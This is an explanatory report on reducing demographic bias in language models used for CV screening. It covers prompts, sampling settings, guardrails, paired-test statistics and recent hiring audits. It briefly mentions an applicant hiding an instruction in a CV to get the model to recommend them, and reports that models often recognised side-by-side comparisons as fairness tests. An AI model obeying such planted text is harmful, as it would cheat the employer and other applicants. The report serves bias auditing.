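# Safeguards against demographic bias in deployed language models: what prompts, settings and guardrails achieve

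## What can a deployer change to reduce demographic bias?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies and public bodies use such models to sort job applications, assess loans, summarise medical notes and answer requests for advice. A model shows demographic bias when it treats people differently based on a characteristic such as race, sex, age or religion, even though everything relevant to the task is the same. Most organisations that use these models did not train them and cannot easily alter them. To reduce bias, they instead edit the model's input, give it instructions, change its settings and check its output.

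Suppose a logistics firm receives 10,000 CVs a year and pays to use a model that another company trained. The firm's software sends each CV to the model, which recommends an interview or a rejection to a recruiter. If the model recommends interviewing Emily Clark and rejecting Fatima Khan when their CVs differ only in the name, and does the same across many such pairs, the firm's screening tool is biased.

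### What counts as demographic bias

The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (2026) defines bias broadly, as the systematic favouring of certain groups, perspectives or outcomes. A narrower definition is a difference in treatment between otherwise identical people. It has the advantage that researchers can invent such people for an experiment. In a paired test, they write one CV, change the name, submit both versions and compare the answers. The narrower definition covers bias in either direction, so a model that regularly prefers Fatima to Emily is also biased.

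Stereotyped wording is a separate problem. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes representational bias, in which a model's outputs reflect or reinforce stereotypes about a group, from allocative bias, in which the outputs lead to an unequal distribution of jobs, money or other resources. The screening tool could show either one alone. It could reject Fatima in courteous, neutral prose, and a reader would notice the bias only by comparing her rejection with Emily's invitation. Or it could summarise an older applicant's CV with a cliché about discomfort with computers and still recommend her as often as a younger applicant with the same record.

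Unequal outcomes can also arise from real differences between applicants. If a job requires a forklift licence, and 40 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants hold one, a tool that interviews every licence holder and nobody else will interview men at twice the rate of women. Changing the sex stated on a CV would not change the decision, so instructing the model to ignore sex would not change these rates. Whether the job really needs a licence is a separate question, and sometimes a legal one. Conversely, a tool that favours women for office jobs and men for warehouse jobs might select equal shares of both overall while treating applicants who differ only in sex differently in every vacancy.

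### How a language model produces an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are units such as a word or a piece of a word (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025). It uses all the tokens received so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training sets the numbers that govern this calculation, called weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use.

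The model might give Emily's CV a 60 per cent probability of "interview" and a 40 per cent probability of "reject". It computes those figures from text that includes her name as well as her forklift licence. If names like hers appeared more often near words for success in the training text, her name can raise the probability of "interview" by a point or two, and a different name can lower it. The firm has no "ethnicity" field that it could leave blank to prevent this.

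Sampling settings govern how the software picks a token once the model has computed the probabilities. The best known is temperature, which makes the choice more or less random. The model first produces a raw score z for each candidate token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidates. At a temperature of 1, Emily's 60 and 40 per cent stand as they are. At 0.5 they become about 69 and 31, and at 2 about 55 and 45. The formula has no value at 0, so the software simply takes the likeliest token, and "interview" wins every time. The term comes from physics: in a University of New Mexico teaching series on language models, the comparison is with a cold physical system, which stays near its lowest energy state. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the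 technical reference for one of its services, customers may set the temperature between 0 and 2. They may instead use top_p, a setting that discards all but the likeliest tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. A temperature of 0 does not make a model perfectly repeatable, however. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, warns customers that it never guaranteed identical outputs.

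A reasoning mode makes the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps become part of the text from which the model predicts its answer. In a hiring decision, a passage about Emily's six years in a warehouse can therefore change the odds of "interview" or "reject". Users of older models got the same effect by asking for intermediate steps in the prompt. Many current models have a setting for it. OpenAI calls its setting reasoning effort, with levels from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level.

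OpenAI withholds the model's reasoning steps from customers, except as a summary in some cases, partly because they may contain material that breaks its own rules and partly for competitive reasons. A firm that wants a record of the model's reasons has to request a written justification as part of the answer. That justification is also generated text and may not match the hidden steps.

Some of the newest models no longer let deployers set the temperature or turn off reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature and top_p from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow reasoning to be turned off. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's Opus models have returned an error if a customer sets the temperature to anything but the default, and the company recommends steering the model through the prompt. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus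 5.5* says that reasoning is always on in that model and that customers can adjust only its depth. A firm that wants a temperature of 0 or no reasoning must therefore choose a model that still permits it, such as GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, or run a model on its own computers.

### Who controls which layer

Three parties shape the text that a model receives, and each has different powers.

The provider trains the model on text it selects, then adjusts the weights to make the model more useful, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Anthropic describes this procedure, people rank alternative answers, and further training makes the model favour answers like those they ranked higher. The provider also decides how much its customers may change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no customer can override, from defaults,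 which customers can replace with their own instructions.

The deployer, in the example the logistics firm, uses the model in a product or decision process. Its main tool is the system prompt, which comes before the user's input and sets the model's task and rules. The firm might write, "Compare each CV with the job description below. Answer only 'interview' or 'reject'." It writes this once, and its software attaches it to all 10,000 requests. OpenAI calls the customer's text a "developer message" and reserves "system message" for text that OpenAI inserts itself, but researchers commonly use "system prompt" for both.

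The user is the person making an individual request, such as a recruiter asking the tool why it ranked one applicant above another. When instructions conflict, OpenAI intends its models to follow its own instructions over the deployer's, and the deployer's over the user's. If the firm's system prompt tells the model to ignore age and a recruiter types "prefer people under 35", the model should follow the firm's rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the *Model Spec* requires, so an instruction in a system prompt strongly influences the output but does not guarantee it.

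Applicants control none of these layers. A CV reaches the model as data, usually in the same slot as a user's message. OpenAI's rules give quoted text like this no authority, so a hidden line in a CV telling the model to recommend the applicant should have no effect. Applicants also cannot see how the firm has set up the tool. Neumann and colleagues point out that deployers can add instructions without seeing what others in the chain have added, and that end users see none of these additions. The firm could therefore write a fairness rule without knowing whether the provider's instructions already contain one.

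The legal categories do not exactly match the technical ones. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. A body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if the system is for its own use. A firm that builds its own screening tool on a bought-in model may therefore be a provider of that tool in law. Technically it is still a deployer, because it can write the prompt and choose the settings but cannot alter the underlying model.

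### The measures, in the order in which text passes through them

The logistics firm has six common measures available, from the moment a CV arrives to the moment somebody acts on the result.

1. The firm removes identifiers, such as names, pronouns, photographs and dates of birth, so that the model has no demographic detail on which its answer could depend.
2. It adds an anti-bias instruction, a sentence or passage in the prompt that tells the model not to discriminate or to ignore demographic details, so that the answer depends on qualifications alone.
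3. It turns on a reasoning mode or prescribes an answer format, so that the verdict follows from job-related evidence that the model has already set out.
4. It lowers the temperature, so that two equal applicants do not receive different answers by chance.
5. It passes the output through a filter, which is meant to catch discriminatory text before anyone relies on it.
6. It has a person review some or all of the recommendations, so that someone with knowledge of the case can overrule a bad one.

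Ordinary software or a second model removes identifiers before the screening model receives anything. The hard part is deciding what counts as an identifier. A CV without a name may still list a women's college, a mosque's youth club or a postcode in a mostly Black neighbourhood. Each is a proxy, a detail that suggests a protected trait. Some proxies are also qualifications, so deleting the college entry also removes the applicant's degree.

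A deployer can add an anti-bias instruction to the text around the CV without changing the CV itself. The instruction can be a single sentence, such as "Do not discriminate on the basis of race, sex or age", or several paragraphs that cite the law and describe how to handle doubtful cases. It changes the model's output probabilities only to the extent that training has taught the model to act on such instructions.

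The firm can choose the format of the model's answer, such as a yes or no, a score from 1 to 10, a ranking of twenty applicants, or a separate mark for each requirement in the job description. OpenAI lets customers submit a template that the output must match, so the firm can make the model fill in "years of warehouse experience" and "licences held" before it reaches a field for the recommendation. This has much the same aim as a reasoning mode. The next setting, temperature, applies to every token the model generates, including its reasoning.

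A guardrail is a separate classifier, rule or model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks, edits or flags them. One type is an output filter. A simple rule might search a draft rejection letter for words about age, while a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, might estimate how likely the letter is to contain a stereotype. The UK guidance says such a filter can either suppress the text or flag it for a person to decide. Similarly, OpenAI's moderation models can either score a text or block it. Providers also run guardrails that the deployer did not ask for. Those Anthropic describes for Claude Opus 5.5 cover cybersecurity and biology, which leaves the deployer to check for discrimination.

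Human review comes last and can take different forms. A recruiter can read every CV alongside the model's recommendation, see only the cases that a filter has flagged, or check a random sample each month. Reading every CV lets the recruiter correct a decision before the applicant hears of it. A monthly sample can reveal a pattern of bias, but only after those applicants have received their decisions.

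### Why deployers rarely retrain the model

A deployer can instead change the model's weights through fine-tuning, which continues its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as CVs on which equally qualified applicants receive equal marks. Fine-tuning acts on the source of the bias, but the firm in the example has practical reasons to avoid it.

Changing a prompt is cheaper than fine-tuning a model. Sending a 100-token anti-bias instruction with each of 10,000 CVs a year adds a million input tokens, for which Anthropic charges $4 on Claude Opus 5.5. Reasoning costs more because output tokens are priced at $20 per million, but 500 tokens of reasoning per CV would still add only about $100 a year. Fine-tuning requires suitable examples, computing time and people who know how to do it. The UK guidance rates the computing cost of prompt changes as minimal, fine-tuning as high and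 reinforcement learning as very high.

A system prompt is also quicker to change than a fine-tuned model. The firm can rewrite the prompt in the morning and screen CVs with it in the afternoon, or restore the old version if something goes wrong. A fine-tuned model has to be trained and then tested, since training that changes one behaviour can disturb others.

Often a firm cannot retrain the model itself because it has no access to the weights. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own or their partners' computers and sell access to the models. A provider may offer fine-tuning as a service, but it decides which models customers can fine-tune and on what terms. Firms that use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can retrain it if they have the staff and hardware.

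Providers also retire models quickly. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and a firm that had fine-tuned it would have to start again on a successor. A firm can copy a system prompt to the new model in minutes, but the prompt may have a different effect there, and the settings may differ too. When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so a firm that relied on the default would have moved to the lower level just by changing the model's name.

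## How does a paired test show whether a safeguard works?

An instruction that reduces bias in one model may do nothing in its successor, so a deployer has to measure the effect on the model it uses. The logistics firm could run the same pairs of CVs through its tool with and without the safeguard, then compare the two demographic gaps. The hard part is telling a real change from chance. Economists developed most of the method by testing human employers, long before language models were used to screen CVs.

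### From fictitious applicants to paired prompts

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. They sent most employers four CVs, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, to one CV and a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, to the other. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The names were the only systematic difference between the two sets of CVs.

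Bertrand and Mullainathan also counted the results by advertisement. White applicants did better in 111 cases and Black applicants in 46. Employers treated the two groups equally in the other 1,166, but in 1,103 of those they called nobody.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, with four pairs for each job. Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 percentage points.

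The experiment is cleaner with language models. An employer would notice two identical CVs under different names, so the economists had to use different CVs and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. A model that receives each CV in a separate request can't see the other, so researchers can submit the same text twice and change only the name.

Names signal race only indirectly. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that some employers might not notice a name or connect it with a race, and that names can also suggest social class. A paired test that changes only names therefore measures the response to everything a name suggests.

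### The gap, the flip rate and McNemar's test

Suppose the firm takes 1,000 CVs and makes two versions of each, one with a name like Emily Clark (version A) and one with a name like Fatima Khan (version B). It asks the model for a separate verdict on each of the 2,000 versions. Then it adds an anti-bias instruction to the system prompt and repeats the test.

| Result in 1,000 pairs | No safeguard | With the instruction |
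|---|---|---|
| Model invites only A | 90 | 60 |
| Model invites only B | 50 | 45 |
| Model gives both the same decision | 860 | 895 |
| Demographic gap, in favour of A | 4.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Flip rate | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| McNemar's statistic | 11.4 | 2.1 |

If b is the number of pairs in which only A succeeds, c the number in which only B succeeds, and n the number of pairs, then

demographic gap = (b − c) / n

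flip rate = (b + c) / n

Unlike the flip rate, the gap shows which name is favoured overall. If the counts were 70 and 70, Emily would have lost an interview because of her name as often as she gained one, so the gap would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 14 per cent.

McNemar's test, a standard check for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the pairs with different decisions. If the names gave neither side an advantage, each of those pairs would be like a coin toss, and the 140 in the first run should divide roughly 70 to 70. The statistic measures how far the actual split departs from that:

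χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Without the safeguard instruction, the statistic is 40² / 140, or 11.4. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With the instruction, the statistic is 15² / 105, or 2.1, which is below the threshold.

Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a hiring audit of fourteen models. Subtracting 1 here gives 10.9 and 1.9, so the verdicts stay the same. The choice matters more when few pairs have different decisions. For small and moderate samples, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend an adjusted calculation, the mid-p test.

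### Why "significant before, not after" is not evidence of an effect

The firm cannot yet conclude that the instruction worked, even though the gap was significant before the firm added it and is not significant now. The remaining gap may not be zero, since the 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 1.5 points runs from about −0.5 to +3.5. More importantly, the firm has tested each gap against zero but has not yet tested the change between them.

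Gelman and Stern (2006) gave the best-known description of this error in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. Suppose the instruction has no effect, so the true gap is the same in both runs, and each run has an even chance of detecting it. Exactly one run will then be significant half the time. In a quarter of all experiments, only the run without the safeguard will be significant, and the safeguard will wrongly appear to work. Bland and Altman (2011) found the same problem in medical trials in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*. When researchers test two groups separately instead of comparing them directly, the false-alarm rate can reach 50 per cent.

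The firm should estimate the change and its uncertainty. The standard error, which measures how much a result would vary from one sample of pairs to another, is for a single gap

SE = √[ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / √n

This gives a standard error of 1.18 points without the safeguard and 1.02 points with it. If the firm treats the two runs as independent, the standard error of the change is √(1.18² + 1.02²), or 1.56 points. The change of −2.5 points then has a rough 95 per cent interval of −5.6 to +0.6, so the instruction could have removed the entire gap or widened it slightly.

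But the runs are not independent, because they used the same 1,000 pairs. The firm can score each pair +1 if the model invited only A, −1 if it invited only B and 0 if it made the same decision for both. It then subtracts each pair's first-run score from its second-run score. The average difference is still −2.5 points, but its standard error now depends on how many pairs' scores changed.

Suppose the instruction's only effect was to equalise some of the unequal decisions. Of the 90 pairs that favoured A, 30 now receive equal treatment, as do 5 of the 50 that favoured B. Because only these 35 pairs changed, the interval narrows to between −3.6 and −1.4, and the firm has good evidence that the instruction reduced the gap.

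Suppose instead that all 140 unequal pairs from the first run received equal treatment in the second, while 105 other pairs became unequal. The totals in the table would be the same, but 245 pairs would have changed, and the interval would again run from −5.6 to +0.6.

The table alone cannot show which of these happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends planning a comparison so that each item's result is kept, because nobody can recover those results from two averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the extra precision from paired differences "free" because it requires no additional test items. A vendor that publishes only the gaps before and after withholds information that a customer needs to check its claim.

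### Separating bias from noise

The flip rate in the example fell by 3.5 points, and the interval for that drop excludes zero even if the firm treats the runs as independent. But some flips happen by chance. A model that has a 90 per cent chance of accepting any applicant, whatever the name, will decide differently on the two CVs in a pair 18 per cent of the time. A safeguard that only made the model's decisions more consistent would lower that figure without reducing bias. To measure how many flips are due to chance, researchers submit the same CV more than once and count how often the decision changes.

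Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) used such repeats in *AgentFairBench*, a test of hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote fictional profiles without demographic details and gave each one six names, for White, Black and Hispanic men and women. They sent each version as a separate request, usually two or three times, and collected 7,909 decisions from four models. They also checked how the names were perceived and found that the names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but that perceived social class varied with race.

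An early draft of their paper mistook noise for bias. For each profile, the researchers compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two runs of the same input. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second, which they read as substantial bias. But six scores usually spread more widely than two, even when they differ only by noise. If that noise is normally distributed, the expected ratio with no bias is 2.25.

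The flip rate has the same problem when researchers count a flip whenever six versions don't all get the same decision. The model that accepts each person with a probability of 90 per cent produces a flip 47 per cent of the time with six versions, compared with 18 per cent with two. Figures from tests with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable.

Morla and colleagues corrected the comparison by dividing the spread of the six groups' scores by the spread that six noisy repeats would produce. Among the 23 combinations of model, task and prompt with a stable noise estimate, the median ratio was 0.88, so the typical spread between groups was no wider than noise. They also shuffled the group labels within each set of six scores to test whether the same groups scored higher or lower more often than expected by chance. Four of the 34 combinations showed such a pattern after correction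 for multiple testing, all of them in hiring. In each, names suggesting White men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. These effects became significant only after the researchers doubled the number of hiring profiles from 12 to 24.

### How the format of the question changes the result

Studies have found bias both for and against the same groups, sometimes in the same model. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, suspected that the design of the tests caused these conflicting findings. The benchmark combines 75 templates for appeals for charitable aid with medical costs, rent or education with names suggesting four racial groups and two sexes, making 600 appeals. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among the applicants.

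The gaps were all small, and their direction depended on the format. When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than White applicants, Hispanic applicants 0.06 higher and Asian applicants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian applicants came 0.067 positions behind White applicants. Hispanic applicants came 0.044 positions behind, though the interval for that estimate just includes zero, and Black applicants showed no difference.

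Models divided the money more equally when the comparison was obvious. In transparent prompts, every applicant told the same story and only the names differed. The typical model split the money equally every time, and the average racial gap was $36. In disguised prompts, the applicants had different stories, and Lukk rotated the names so that each group received each story equally often. The typical model then split the money equally by race 2 per cent of the time, and the average racial gap rose to $121.

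Part of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. A model that splits the money equally produces no such differences. The applicants' stories also mattered far more than their names. People who needed help because of outside circumstances received $469 more than people whose own choices had caused the need.

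Lukk offered three possible explanations for the equal splits. The models may have detected a test, responded to a familiar pattern from training, or given equal answers to equal cases. The third explanation alone does not account for the gaps in the disguised prompts.

### Vohra and Ravikiran's test in hiring, lending and medicine

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (September 2026) examined whether Lukk's reversal extends beyond charity. They took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage from AgentFairBench and combined every profile with 40 names. Two open-weight models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three proprietary ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) processed 40,726 requests. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

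The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance. In each domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. Chance alone would make about two of 36 such tests significant at the 5 per cent level, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the comparisons was significant.

In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names, about half the advantage Lukk had found. Taken on its own, the interval of +0.002 to +0.092 narrowly excludes zero, so a small advantage in ratings may exist. The main test, which looked for a reversal between the rating and ranking of Black applicants in hiring, found a difference of +0.01 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.15 to +0.17. In the yes-or-no format, the models shortlisted 56 per cent of applicants,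 and the racial gap was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval of −0.5 to +0.2. The test could reliably have detected a hiring gap of about half a percentage point, far smaller than the gaps economists measured among human employers.

#### Could the test have missed a gap?

A test that finds no disparity is informative only if it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran first planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It returned 0.48 for a planted disparity of 0.50, and 0.19 for one of 0.25. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, it returned 0.08 and 0.03, but with intervals that included zero. The method can therefore reliably detect large gaps, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

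Vohra and Ravikiran also used equivalence tests. In these, the researcher chooses a gap size that would matter and tests whether the data rule it out, whereas the usual test checks whether the gap differs from zero. They took their gap sizes from Lukk's published results. For hiring ratings, the data excluded an advantage larger than 0.084 points, just below Lukk's 0.090.

The original ranking data were too imprecise to support such a conclusion. After seeing them, the researchers added 12,000 ranked applications and could then rule out a hiring penalty larger than 0.052 positions. Lukk's penalty was larger, at 0.067 positions, but it was for Asian names, while the 0.052 limit comes from comparing Black and White names. In lending and triage, the test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so it could have missed a penalty the size of Lukk's.

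The researchers also ran Lukk's original appeals through their five models. Both gaps were in the same direction as his, but both intervals included zero. Something about the charitable appeals may produce the effect, but the experiment does not identify what.

#### Ties and recognition of the test

The ranking arm used four kinds of group. The researchers also showed each model a request it had received and asked it to state the purpose, either by choosing from a list or in its own words.

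| Four applications in one ranking | Tied | "Fairness test", from a list | "Fairness test", own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Profiles of different quality, names from four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Profiles of different quality, names from one racial group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

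The models tied every group of profiles that were identical except for race or a hobby. Because hobbies produced ties too, the ties on race do not show that a model conceals a racial preference when it recognises a test. They also do not show that it has no preference, since the instructions allowed equal ranks and the profiles were otherwise equal. A firm that tests a safeguard on otherwise identical CVs side by side may find a perfect score both with and without the safeguard.

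Models declare ties less reliably when the two CVs are worded differently. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reworded one CV in each pair while keeping the qualifications equal, and the models they tested did not reliably decline to choose between the two.

Giving the models a list of options inflated how often they identified requests as fairness tests. They chose that answer, when it was available, for 74 per cent of rankings with names from a single racial group, even though these contained no racial comparison. When the models described the requests in their own words, they called 5 per cent of these rankings fairness tests, and none of the single applications. Disguised or separate requests therefore seem much less recognisable than identical CVs side by side, although a model's description of a request is only indirect evidence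 of what influenced its decision.

#### The position effect and a mistake in the wording test

The first application in a list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The data are too uncertain to establish that position matters more than demographics, but they show that tests need to control for order. If a test always listed Emily first, the advantage of being first could look like a preference for her name. Vohra and Ravikiran controlled for order by placing each racial group in each position equally often.

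A further experiment varied the wording of the instruction, as a test of an anti-bias instruction would. At first, one new wording appeared to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to White applicants. But the design was flawed because the Black names in this smaller sample happened to be on weaker CVs. When the researchers compared wordings on the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01. A firm that used different CVs before and after adding a safeguard could make the same mistake.

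The other arms made little difference. Submitting decisions through a software function instead of as text produced no detectable gap. With reasoning on, the rating advantage for Black names in two models fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, but this test was exploratory and covered only hiring.

The study's scope is narrow. Names were the only sign of race and sex, and the 12 profiles per domain cover few kinds of applicant. The minimal prompts lacked the company descriptions and detailed rules that a deployed tool might contain. The temperature was 0 and reasoning was off wherever the provider allowed it. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested no safeguard, so their results show only whether there was a gap to reduce.

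### What a test of a safeguard needs

A firm also needs to run the same pairs through the same model without the safeguard. A firm that tested one of Vohra and Ravikiran's five models only with its anti-bias instruction in place would probably have found a gap near zero and might have wrongly credited the instruction. A third run that replaces the instruction with neutral text of the same length would also help. Morla and colleagues used such a control to separate the effect of asking for reasoning from the effect of a longer prompt.

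The firm needs to know its detection floor for the change in the gap as well as for each gap. By a common convention, the floor is 2.8 times the standard error, and a test would detect a change of that size four times out of five. If the firm treats its two runs of 1,000 pairs as independent, the floor is 4.4 points, and the test has about a one-in-four chance of missing an instruction that removed the entire 4-point gap. Comparing the runs pair by pair lowers the floor to 1.6 points in the case where only 35 pairs changed.

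The test should cover every format the tool uses. If the firm's software first scores each CV and then ranks the best twenty, the firm will learn little about the ranking by testing only the scores. To test the ranking, the firm should mix CVs of different quality, rotate the names across them and vary the order of the CVs.

Finally, the firm should compare overall acceptance rates with and without the instruction. An instruction that made the model reject everyone would reduce both the gap and the flip rate to zero. Even if the acceptance rate is stable, the model could still be choosing the wrong people. Castleman and colleagues check for this using pairs in which one candidate has all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96 per cent of these pairs. If the firm's own figure fell sharply after it added the instruction, the instruction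 would have narrowed the gap but made screening worse.

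## How large are the gaps before a deployer adds any safeguard?

In recent models, most measured racial gaps in hiring are smaller than two percentage points, and more of them favour Black applicants than White ones. Gaps by sex usually favour women. Disabled applicants and people on low incomes are still often treated less favourably, and gaps of every kind tend to grow when a case leaves room for judgement. A firm that assumes its model shares the prejudices of human employers may therefore choose a safeguard that widens existing gaps.

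### Fourteen models in the role of a hiring manager

For their hiring audit of June 2026, Gao and colleagues adapted the method that Kline and colleagues had used on employers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The prompt told the model to act as an HR manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview, and it contained no anti-bias instruction. Each model judged 24,024 pairs on race, and all but one also judged 48,048 pairs on sex.

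The table shows which group each model favoured and by how many percentage points. A dagger marks a gap whose 95 per cent interval includes zero. The flip rate covers only the racial pairs.

| Model and year of release | Race gap | Flip rate (race) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | White 2.12 | 5.8% | Men 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 2024 | Black 0.35† | 9.5% | Women 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | Black 0.61 | 3.8% | Women 1.85 |
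| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | Black 3.01 | 15.2% | Women 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 2024 | Black 0.16† | 3.7% | Women 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2025 | Black 0.70 | 4.1% | Women 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 | Black 0.37 | 8.1% | Women 0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b, 2025 | Black 0.16† | 11.7% | Women 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 | Black 1.04 | 9.2% | Women 2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, 2025 | Black 0.40 | 6.9% | not reported |
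| Qwen3.5-397B, 2026 | Black 1.04 | 5.6% | Women 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | Black 0.14† | 7.4% | Men 0.11† |
| Gemma-4-31B, 2026 | Black 0.67 | 2.3% | Women 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | Black 1.60 | 5.9% | Women 0.67 |

Gao and colleagues list Claude Haiku 4.5 under October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it, but the correction does not change the pattern.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by two percentage points, almost exactly the margin that Kline and colleagues found among employers. The gap made a smaller proportional difference to an applicant's chance of success with the model, however, because GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 per cent of applicants, while the employers contacted 24 per cent.

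Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants and four showed no clear gap. For two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, the gap is no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models with results on sex favoured women.

GPT-oss-120b showed no clear racial gap, but it still gave the two applicants different decisions in 11.7 per cent of the pairs, favouring the White applicant 1,382 times and the Black applicant 1,421 times. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and treated the answers as deterministic, so their audit does not separate reactions to particular names from random variation in the answers.

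Other hiring tests find an advantage for women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which set its test in Japan, all five models scored women above equally qualified men, and the difference was significant for four of them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 14.46 per cent advantage for women across its models. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, the models picked women more often than men and Black candidates more often than White ones.

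The gap between women's and men's scores may depend on how the job advert is worded. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women an average score of 6.72 for adverts with "agentic" wording, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, and 7.53 for adverts that stressed cooperation. Men's scores did not depend on the wording. These averages compare women's scores across two kinds of advert, not women's scores with men's, so they do not establish a preference for men.

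Some tests find little or no demographic gap. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in five recent models. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), changing demographic details flipped 2.2 per cent of decisions on average across eleven models, and the rate stayed within the 5 per cent noise baseline in all ten fields. Cues of authority flipped 5.8 per cent. The paper credits safety training and guardrails for the low demographic figure, but it tested only models that had already had such training, so it cannot measure how much the training reduced the rate.

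### Did post-training reverse the direction?

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to post-training, which adjusts a model's weights after its initial training, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for White applicants in the original training text, that later post-training pushed models past neutrality, and that better techniques have since brought them back towards it.

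OpenAI's models fit this account, moving from a 2.12-point gap in favour of White applicants to a 0.61-point gap in favour of Black applicants and then to no clear gap. Other companies' models fit it less well. GLM-5.1, the newest in the audit, still favoured Black applicants by 1.60 points, and Meta's two Llama models differ by almost three points although they came out only four months apart. Because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023, the audit cannot separate the effect of a model's age from that model's peculiarities. An earlier experiment by Veldanda and colleagues (2023) found no detectable bias in a handful of models, but Gao and colleagues object that its CVs differed in quality.

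A more direct test compares the same model before and after post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) does this for ten pairs of models, as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. In each prompt, the model chose between two candidates with different qualifications, whose sex, race and disability status were stated. A regression then separated the effect of each demographic detail on the choice from the effect of the qualifications.

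For post-trained models, the estimates imply that a woman would beat an otherwise equal man about 53 times in 100. A Black candidate would beat a White one 52 times, and a disabled candidate would beat a non-disabled one 48 times. Post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty two and a half times as large.

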